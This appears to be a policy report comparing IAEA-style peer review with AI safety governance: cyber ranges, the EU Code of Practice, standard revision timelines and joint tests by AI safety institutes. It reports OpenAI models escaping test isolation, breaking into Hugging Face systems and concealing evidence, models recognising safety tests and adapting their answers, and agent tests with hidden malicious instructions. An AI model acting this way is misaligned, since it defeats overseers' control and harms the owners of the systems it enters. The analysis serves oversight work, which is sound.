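
The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives models from competing developers the same cyber tests. Some tests use "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into. One range imitates a company's network. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In results UK AISI published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10.

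The difference between three successes and two is too small to show which model was better. The comparison is still more useful to a reviewer than two companies' self-assessments, because both models were tested on the same network and neither developer graded the result. Counting completed steps also shows how far a model got when it failed, much as INES can be used to rate a serious fault that stopped short of an accident.

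The institute cautioned that success on the range did not prove that the models could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's Critical level is specifically about hardened targets, so a perfect score on this range would not establish whether a model had reached it.

Tests like this also become too easy. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news summaries, later carried a report that OpenAI models had passed what was described as the hardest British cyber test. Once all the best models pass, evaluators can use the range to confirm that they are dangerous but not to distinguish between them, a problem that has never arisen with measuring radiation in sieverts.

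### Loss of control or bad engineering

A deeper disagreement is about what the standards should guard against. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, several OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. Two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, drew opposite conclusions from the incident.

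Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and publish their findings without UN approval. Commenting on the panel's study of the incident in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control required a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

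Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that such incidents were "totally preventable". He thought the agents had done exactly what people asked and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts much of this in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Its default interpretation of the incident is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, and it calls this the immediate lesson. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

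LeCun and the UN panel differ most clearly over whether anyone had given the agents the goal they pursued. LeCun thinks someone had, and OpenAI was indeed testing their ability to attack computer systems. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's reply that the developers had not assigned the goal of cheating on the evaluation and concealing the evidence. The panel adds that as a system improves, it makes fewer ordinary errors but pursues a wrong goal more effectively. A better sandbox would solve the problem if LeCun is right, but if the panel is right, it would help only until a more capable agent found the next gap.

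In a later experiment, OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in a simulated environment, with decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests. Astra, which OpenAI had trained more heavily to respect restrictions, never did. Sol's result suggests that the behaviour was not just an accident of one badly built sandbox. Astra's seems to support LeCun's view that engineers can fix such faults.

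But METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. According to the summaries on AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI has since found that newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and adapt their answers. A score of zero is therefore hard to interpret, and more tests of the same kind would not settle the argument.

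Others think the main danger comes from people. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, said that forecasts of extinction were better understood as "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues had studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to extinction. They could not rule out extinction, but found that each route required human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles.

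These disagreements matter less for some standards than for others. The panel found that network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and emergency response had all failed at once. Bengio, LeCun and Vermeer could presumably all support a requirement to do those things properly. LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The three would be much less likely to agree on requirements for how companies train models, or on when a developer had done enough for a review team to close a finding.

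### Possible routes to agreement

The International AI Safety Report, an international scientific review which Bengio also leads, has done the most to assemble the evidence. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The writers issued two shorter updates in between, on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards and risk management in November, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. According to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, the 2026 edition divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread use.

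The report gives reviewers a common vocabulary and shows them where the evidence is thin. For instance, it reports that there was too little data to tell whether attackers or defenders had gained more from AI. But it sets no level at which a capability becomes unacceptable. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites it as evidence that experts have reached no consensus on extinction risk.

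The UN panel is similarly limited by design. Its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy, according to its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It most resembles the UN committee that reviews the effects of radiation. AI has no counterpart to the radiological protection commission, which turns that committee's evidence into recommended limits, or to the IAEA, which turns the limits into standards. Bengio's leading role in both AI bodies may also make his opponents doubt their neutrality, although the panel has a broad membership and took the engineering explanation seriously in its first brief.

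Scientists can agree on research priorities even if they disagree about what counts as dangerous. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May, lists the research problems that participants thought most urgent. Work on these problems could eventually produce better measurements, but reviewers cannot use a list of open questions as a standard for judging a company.

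Governments have sometimes avoided the difficulty by counting computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 10<sup>26</sup> calculations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny of a model's training. He accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Computing power is the closest AI has to a quantity that everyone can measure in the same units. Unlike radiation dose, it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the harm the model might cause, so reviewers can use it to choose which models to examine but not to reach a verdict on them.

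A common incident scale looks more promising. The OECD proposed a standard way of reporting AI incidents in 2025. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorted losses of control into three degrees: deviation, bounded and strict. It also plotted 12 scenarios from earlier literature by persistence and severity, using economic impact as a proxy for severity. Both axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, so two officials could easily put the same event in different places. INES ratings are also disputed, but they start from radiation doses and quantities of radioactive material released.

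Defence in depth is the part of INES that would transfer best. On a scale that counted failed layers of protection, the Hugging Face incident would rank as serious even though it caused no physical harm, just as Davis-Besse did. Officials could give it that rating without deciding whether AI might escape human control. They would need reports from many places, since the UN panel believes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Australia plans to make AI companies report incidents with rogue agents to the affected organisation and to the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). If other countries required reports in different formats, a common scale would be harder to introduce later.

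### Would agreement on cyber be enough?

IRRS missions can be narrow, as the American and Iranian ones were, so AI reviews could start with a single hazard. Cyber attack is the best candidate because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have thresholds for it, UK AISI has tests that work on any developer's models, and the July incident gave even sceptics of catastrophic risk a reason to want better containment.

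Hacking skill is as useful to people who repair software as to those who attack it, so a high score on a hacking test does not show how much damage will follow. The best tests would also reveal what a country's own security services can do or fear, which may make governments reluctant to share them. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it. An unpublished document cannot serve as a shared standard. The same obstacle faces the 22 countries that made a declaration in September. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that their declaration led to a call for an institution that could bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

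Reviewers could still begin before governments agree on a threshold, because many IAEA requirements are about conduct. An AI equivalent might require a developer to isolate models during cyber tests, monitor them, state in advance how it will score cheating, and notify any outside organisation whose systems its models break into. A visiting team could check each of these from records, interviews and observation. It could not yet overrule OpenAI on whether Astra had reached the Critical level, because that would require an agreed test that specifies how to score results and which version of the model to use.

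If reviews started with a narrow set of hazards, a company with a good report on cyber safety would be tempted to present it as proof that its models were safe in general, even against biological misuse, which the reviewers had not examined. The report would need to state prominently which hazards the team had left out.

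## Keeping standards current: IAEA revisions and the EU Code of Practice

Governments that agreed on safety requirements for AI would have to keep them up to date. The IAEA consults every member state when it revises its standards, and the process typically takes three years or more, which is too slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The European Union has tried a different approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under EU law.

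### How the IAEA writes a standard

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work of writing or revising a safety standard into 14 steps. First, a staff member called the technical officer writes a proposal justifying the new standard or revision. A proposal for a revision must also analyze feedback on the existing text. Other staff review the proposal, followed by committees of national representatives. Separate committees cover nuclear, radiation, transport and waste safety and emergencies, and a proposal may go to several. The Commission on Safety Standards then decides whether drafting can start.

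The technical officer writes the draft with outside experts, and the staff and committees review it. If they approve, the agency sends it to all member states. Governments normally have 120 days to consult interested parties at home and reply with one combined set of comments. Observer organisations may comment too, but if they contradict a member state, the state's view takes precedence. The technical officer lists every comment with a response, and the committees check the responses. At most stages a refusal either sends the draft back for more work or ends the project.

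The procedure gives a minimum time for each step:

| Stage | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Proposal and its reviews | 7 months |
| Drafting | 2 to 12 months |
| First review of the draft by staff and committees | 4 months |
| Consultation of member states | 5 to 7 months |
| Response to comments and second review | 5 months |
| Editing and endorsement by the Commission on Safety Standards | 4 months |
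| Approval by the Board of Governors (Fundamentals and Requirements only) | 3.5 months |
| Publication | 1 month |

These times add up to 28 to 40 months for a Safety Guide and 31.5 to 43.5 months for Safety Requirements. The lower figures assume only two months of drafting, which the agency allows for an addendum to an existing standard. An addendum still goes through the same later steps, though reviewers look only at the new part. Much of the time goes to waiting for meetings, because a committee normally receives its documents two months in advance.

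Real projects can take longer. The IAEA issued its Safety Guide on licensing nuclear installations in 2010, and its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (May 2022) proposed a full revision. Member states had until 25 May 2025 to comment on the draft, according to WNTI's *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*. The consultation therefore ended three years after the proposal, and the remaining steps take at least another ten months, by which time the original text would be about 16 years old.

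There are good reasons to revise the standards slowly. Countries copy them into their own regulations, so every change may oblige them to amend national rules. Slow revision also allows wide consultation, which gives a text its authority when a visiting team cites it. In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) cites national regulations as a reason for stability, but it also calls for a review of how long each step takes and proposes that the total time depend on how new, complex and important for safety the subject is.

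### The revisions after Fukushima

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, the IAEA revised its Safety Requirements to reflect the lessons. It also added a special module on the accident to IRRS missions, which let reviewers ask a regulator what it had learned.

The IAEA dropped the module when it reissued the IRRS guidelines in December 2018, because the revised requirements covered the subject. That was seven years and nine months after the accident, although the requirements had changed earlier.

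The module is a useful precedent for AI because, after a serious incident, reviewers could start asking developers about it well before governments had agreed on new requirements. But the IAEA had time to spend years on the permanent text, since most of the reactors running in 2011 would run for many more years. The AI models involved in an incident would probably be replaced long before a similar procedure finished.

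### How quickly AI would overtake a standard

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version, which requires success 80 per cent of the time.

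A government usually requests an IRRS mission two to three years in advance. At a rate of one doubling every four months, the length of the tasks AI models can handle would grow by a factor of 64 to 512 in that time (six to nine doublings). If the best model could handle 16-hour tasks when the host sent its request, the best model when the reviewers arrived could handle tasks of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 hours, or six months to four years of full-time work for a person.

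This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024:

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13 times | 48 times |
| Four months | 64 times | 512 times |
| 89 days | About 300 times | About 5,000 times |

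METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not confirm increases of this size even if they occurred. The time horizon mostly reflects skill at software tasks, so a model with a time horizon 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a two-year-old description of a model would be nearly useless to a reviewer. A description of how the developer makes decisions would stay useful longer. A rule that developers must isolate models during cyber tests would also last, because it remains sensible as models improve, though it becomes harder to follow.

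Tests go out of date much faster than rules of this kind. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

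The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and the June 2026 version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43. The update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A standard based on the original test would therefore have needed correcting as well as replacing. Under the IAEA procedure, if drafting took a full year, member states would not have received the first draft until 23 months after work began. By then the test would have been of no use for comparing the best models.

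### Who wrote the EU Code

The Code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore carries more force than an IAEA standard usually does, especially since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

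Independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, drafted the Code. Those responsible for the safety chapter had worked in industry, academia and policymaking. According to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they spent nine months on several drafts, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, later confirmed that the Code was adequate.

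This was much quicker than an IAEA standard, but the EU already had a law to interpret and a commission with authority to organise the work. The Code also needed fewer signatures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

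### What the safety chapter fixes and leaves open

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. The first is to have a safety framework and keep it up to date. Before releasing a model, a developer must identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the risks again. It must also monitor the model after release and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

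Some requirements are specific enough for a reviewer to check easily. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Each framework update must include a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and date.

The chapter leaves the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to developers. They also define the risk tiers, the protections required at each tier, and the "trigger points" for lighter tests between full assessments. They must describe and justify these choices, but the Code does not require them to use the same thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level and Google DeepMind's uplift levels could therefore both satisfy it. A reviewer could cite the Code against a developer that had set no tiers, but would find it harder to object to a tier that was too high.

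The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", so the requirement becomes stricter as good practice improves, without anyone rewriting the Code. But the leading developers largely determine what good practice is. One outside reference point is METR's (2025) sample framework based on the Code, which has sections on what should trigger a reassessment and on recording changes.

### How the EU updates the Code

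The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission, and can issue guidance in the meantime. If it changes the text, it will invite the signatories to sign the new version. A company that disliked a stricter version could refuse to sign it or withdraw its existing signature, but the AI Act would still apply.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter had also suggested regular updates, for example every two years, but they wanted emergency updates as well, which could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission's published account of the process does not mention emergency updates. Under the Commission's rules, even an urgent change to the text would need new signatures.

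In September 2026 the Commission's web page still offered the July 2025 text of the Code, and the first two-year review is due by July 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners were calling for full enforcement of the existing Code in November 2026.

The AI Office has instead been refining how companies should read the Code. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses that let a developer consider going ahead with more capable models because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told the meeting that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

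In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) dealt with a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It combines legal analysis with lessons from other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist, which a reviewer would find much easier to use than the commitment itself.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has defended the law's ability to keep up with AI, pointing to advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But in July 2025 the drafters of the safety chapter complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the latest developments and working out what they meant for its work. The office has since made some progress, presenting a survey of new capabilities,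 incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum in November 2026.

### Stable principles with changeable guides

One way to keep a standard current is to separate the parts that should last from those that will not. In its plan, the IAEA expects the Safety Fundamentals and main Requirements to remain largely stable and to apply to as many technologies as possible. The details go into Safety Guides. If a subject is too new for a Guide, the agency can publish a Safety Report, which offers practical methods but is not a standard.

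This structure saves less time than it appears to, because a Safety Guide skips only the Board's approval, which takes three and a half months. Safety Reports fall outside the 14-step procedure, but they lack the authority of a standard. In an IRRS report, a Guide can support only a suggestion. If an AI body kept that rule and put all its technical content into quickly written guides, a developer that ignored the newest guide would receive at most a suggestion.

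### Duties triggered by capability

Duties could also depend on what a model can do, so that they apply as soon as it reaches a certain level of capability. The EU Code already requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A soft-review scheme could ask them to invite reviewers before that happens.

Reviewers might have little time before a release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, whereas an IRRS host has to deliver its self-assessment two months before the team arrives. AI reviewers could assess a model like Astra before its release only if the developer kept its self-assessment up to date and a team was ready to travel, or if the developer agreed to delay the release.

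The trigger also has to be measurable. A trigger based on capability tests has the same problems as the tests, which the developer usually runs. Computing power is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it can go out of date too. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The safety chapter's drafters assumed its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria based on capability.

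### Expiry dates and interim notices

A standard could also lapse on a fixed date unless renewed. The IAEA prefers to revise a text when its subject has changed significantly, however old the text is. That makes sense for rules of conduct, many of which could last for decades. Expiry dates suit capability tests better. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, for example, lasted only 14 months.

When a test expired, the AI body could fill the gap with an interim notice, a short text that took effect at once. The Fukushima module served a similar purpose for IRRS missions. A notice would have less agreement behind it than a full standard, so it should probably also expire after a few months unless governments confirmed it.

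Follow-up visits for AI would need a different rule from the IAEA's, which holds the host to the standards in force at the first mission. An AI review team that followed the IAEA's rule two years later might have to use a test that every leading model now passed. The team could instead keep the original rules of conduct and replace the tests, provided that the host knew this from the start.

### Who can keep up with the revisions

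Frequent revision favours organisations with enough staff to read drafts, run tests and attend meetings at short notice, which are mainly the large developers. The IAEA's 120-day consultation gives a small country time to ask its own experts, whereas an AI body that allowed only two weeks would hear mostly from companies. In the EU, the taskforce that discusses how to apply the Code consists of the Code's signatories.

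Plans for the industry to write its own standards have raised the same concern. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed an American organisation, probably funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for rules, but said the dispute was over "who writes them". Gomez has an interest in the outcome because he competes with these companies, but that does not make his concern unreasonable.

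But slow revision can favour the same developers, because once a standard is out of date, the companies with the newest models decide for themselves which precautions are adequate. Governments would do better to hire people who can keep up. The EU safety chapter's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and cited UK AISI, which had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. An AI body could also copy the IAEA's rule that a member state's comments take precedence over an observer's, though this would help only governments with someone qualified to write the comments.

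## Peer review among the AI safety institutes

Many of the government experts who could write such comments work in AI safety institutes. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes in an international network, which is the closest equivalent in AI to the pool of regulators that supplies reviewers for IRRS missions. The members have tested models together three times and agreed on their first written guidance, but in this work they have not examined any of the institutes themselves.

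### How the Network began

The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members, according to a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute, which is part of NIST, became the first chair. The members chose four priorities: research, testing methods, common ways to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at every stage of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but these criteria are too general to give a reviewer much to cite.

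In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably mattered too. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". Britain's institute had also replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Still, the Network's new name describes its work more accurately, and governments can cooperate on measurement without agreeing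 on which dangers matter most.

Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. In early 2026 it published UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. They had not settled how much information to share or how flexible a standard report template should be. Britain also committed to turning the points of agreement into more detailed guidance that year. As described, the coordinator drafts texts and brings members together but has no say over how other institutes work.

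### The first joint test: three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They all tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and their technical staff met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports results from two tests that all three ran, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

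| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, per cent correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points once the teams fixed these differences. A small gap remained between the British and American scores, and their margins of error still did not overlap.

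The differences on SQuAD 2.0 came from deliberate choices. The American team refined its prompts, gave the model detailed instructions and let it reason before answering. The other two teams used basic instructions and no reasoning. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Neither laboratory had made a mistake, but they had measured the model's performance with different amounts of help. If a rule had required extra precautions above a score of 80, only the American result would have triggered it.

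After the exercise, the institutes discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results. They also found it useful to report a range of scores for different prompting methods instead of a single number. These lessons are modest, partly because the institutes wanted to practise working together rather than learn anything new about Llama, so they chose easy tests that leading models could already nearly complete.

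### The second: ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) published a full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The list of participants includes every member except the United States. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, to see whether the models' safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

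Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other institutes translated prompts and graded the responses in languages their staff knew. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

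A third AI model graded the same responses, and the institutes compared its verdicts with those of their staff. The AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses, 15 per cent of Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. They most often disagreed over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The AI grader accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

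Some disagreements came from national law. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether the models would help infringe copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The prompt was therefore useless there, although it might have worked in a country with longer protection. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each country instead of translating them literally, and running every test more than once.

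### The third: AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It had the same participants as the second. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. The Network published the exercise in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver.

In Singapore's part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but sent the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it should have ignored. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. Many failures involved broken tools or poor translation, so the figures do not measure safety alone. The agents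 also sometimes identified the environment as simulated.

In response to the previous exercise, the institutes used two AI graders instead of one and removed the AI's verdicts from the human graders' sheets, where they might have influenced the grading. One AI grader still disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The humans also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent could safely send a doctor a patient's details without removing the name.

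Only the British, Australian and EU institutes ran the hacking tests. They used two public sets of tasks: Cybench, with 40 difficult problems, and Intercode, with 79 easier ones. Each institute started from the same settings and then varied one at a time:

- The wording of the agent's instructions and the removal of individual tools had no significant effect.
- Doubling the amount of text the agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes.
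- Running ten attempts at each task instead of five did little to reduce uncertainty.
- More randomness in the output made one of the models, Model E, significantly less successful.

The choice of task set mattered most. These findings may not apply to better models, which could make good use of a larger token limit.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a web summary of the same work, attributes the effect of randomness to the other model, Model F. The error is minor, but it shows that institutes that had closely checked one another's data could still publish an incorrect account of it.

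### The agreed practice of 2026

The Network's main joint product in 2026 was *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Members completed it around their July meeting in Seoul, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it later that month. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the Network's first such guidance. Members also continued to work in pairs. For example, Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart evaluated whether AI agents leak data.

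*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses several of the problems that the joint tests revealed. It recommends that evaluators validate an AI grader against human judgement, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the provider and every setting. Evaluators should adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because tuning and testing on the same questions is one of the most common serious mistakes. They should also check for models that cheat or seem to recognise a test.

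This is the institutes' nearest equivalent to an IAEA standard, but it has three weaknesses as a basis for review. It uses "should" throughout, so, like a Safety Guide, it could support only a suggestion. It is written for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, so it does not directly address how a government institute should operate. It also leaves out tests of agents and of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and the interpretation of results, which together cover most of the evidence needed to judge dangerous capabilities.

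CAISI considerably influenced the guidance, even though the United States is missing from the participant lists of the last two tests. The guidance builds on CAISI's NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated tests that NIST intended for voluntary adoption and opened for public comment until March 2026. The third joint test had also used CAISI's version of Cybench.

### Comparing measurements, not institutions

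The joint tests resemble a common practice in chemistry and physics, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and investigate any differences. This can show that a laboratory's method is faulty, but not whether the laboratory tests the right things, whether its customers influence its reports, or whether anyone acts on the results.

An IRRS team would ask those questions of a regulator. In the joint tests, no institute invited others to examine its mandate or its contracts with developers, and no report made a recommendation to an institute. The published scores and lessons were about models and methods. Later exercises were even further from peer review, because the institutes divided the work instead of repeating each other's. The American and British institutes also divided the work when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. According to NIST,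 they ran "separate but complementary tests".

The first exercise included one real case of peer review. Singapore let foreign colleagues read its code and transcripts, they helped find a fault, and Singapore corrected its result. This took only a few weeks and apparently caused no embarrassment, although the Network published the old score beside the new one. The episode suggests that institutes will accept each other's criticism when the subject is technical and the model is open to everyone. They might be less willing if the criticism concerned their relations with ministers or companies.

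AI Safety Asia (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation on AI governance, argues that joint tests also build the trust officials need to call each other in a crisis. This is plausible because the first teams met every week, but nobody has yet published evidence that a joint test helped during a real incident.

### What an IRRS team would find to review

The table compares six of the ten IRRS modules with the powers of four institutes. It describes the institutes, not other regulators in their countries.

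| IRRS module | UK AISI | CAISI (United States) | Japan's institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government responsibilities | Partial: the government sets its role without a dedicated law | Partial, as in Britain | Partial, as in Britain | Yes: the AI Act sets out duties and powers |
| Authorization (licensing) | None | None | None | None: developers notify the Commission but need no licence |
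| Safety assessment | Yes, with developers' agreement | Yes, with developers' agreement | Partial: develops and runs tests | Yes: it can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Inspection | None | None | None | Partial: it can demand access to a model |
| Enforcement | None | None | None | Yes: the Commission can fine developers |
| Regulations and guides | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | Partial: it supervises the Code and issues guidelines |

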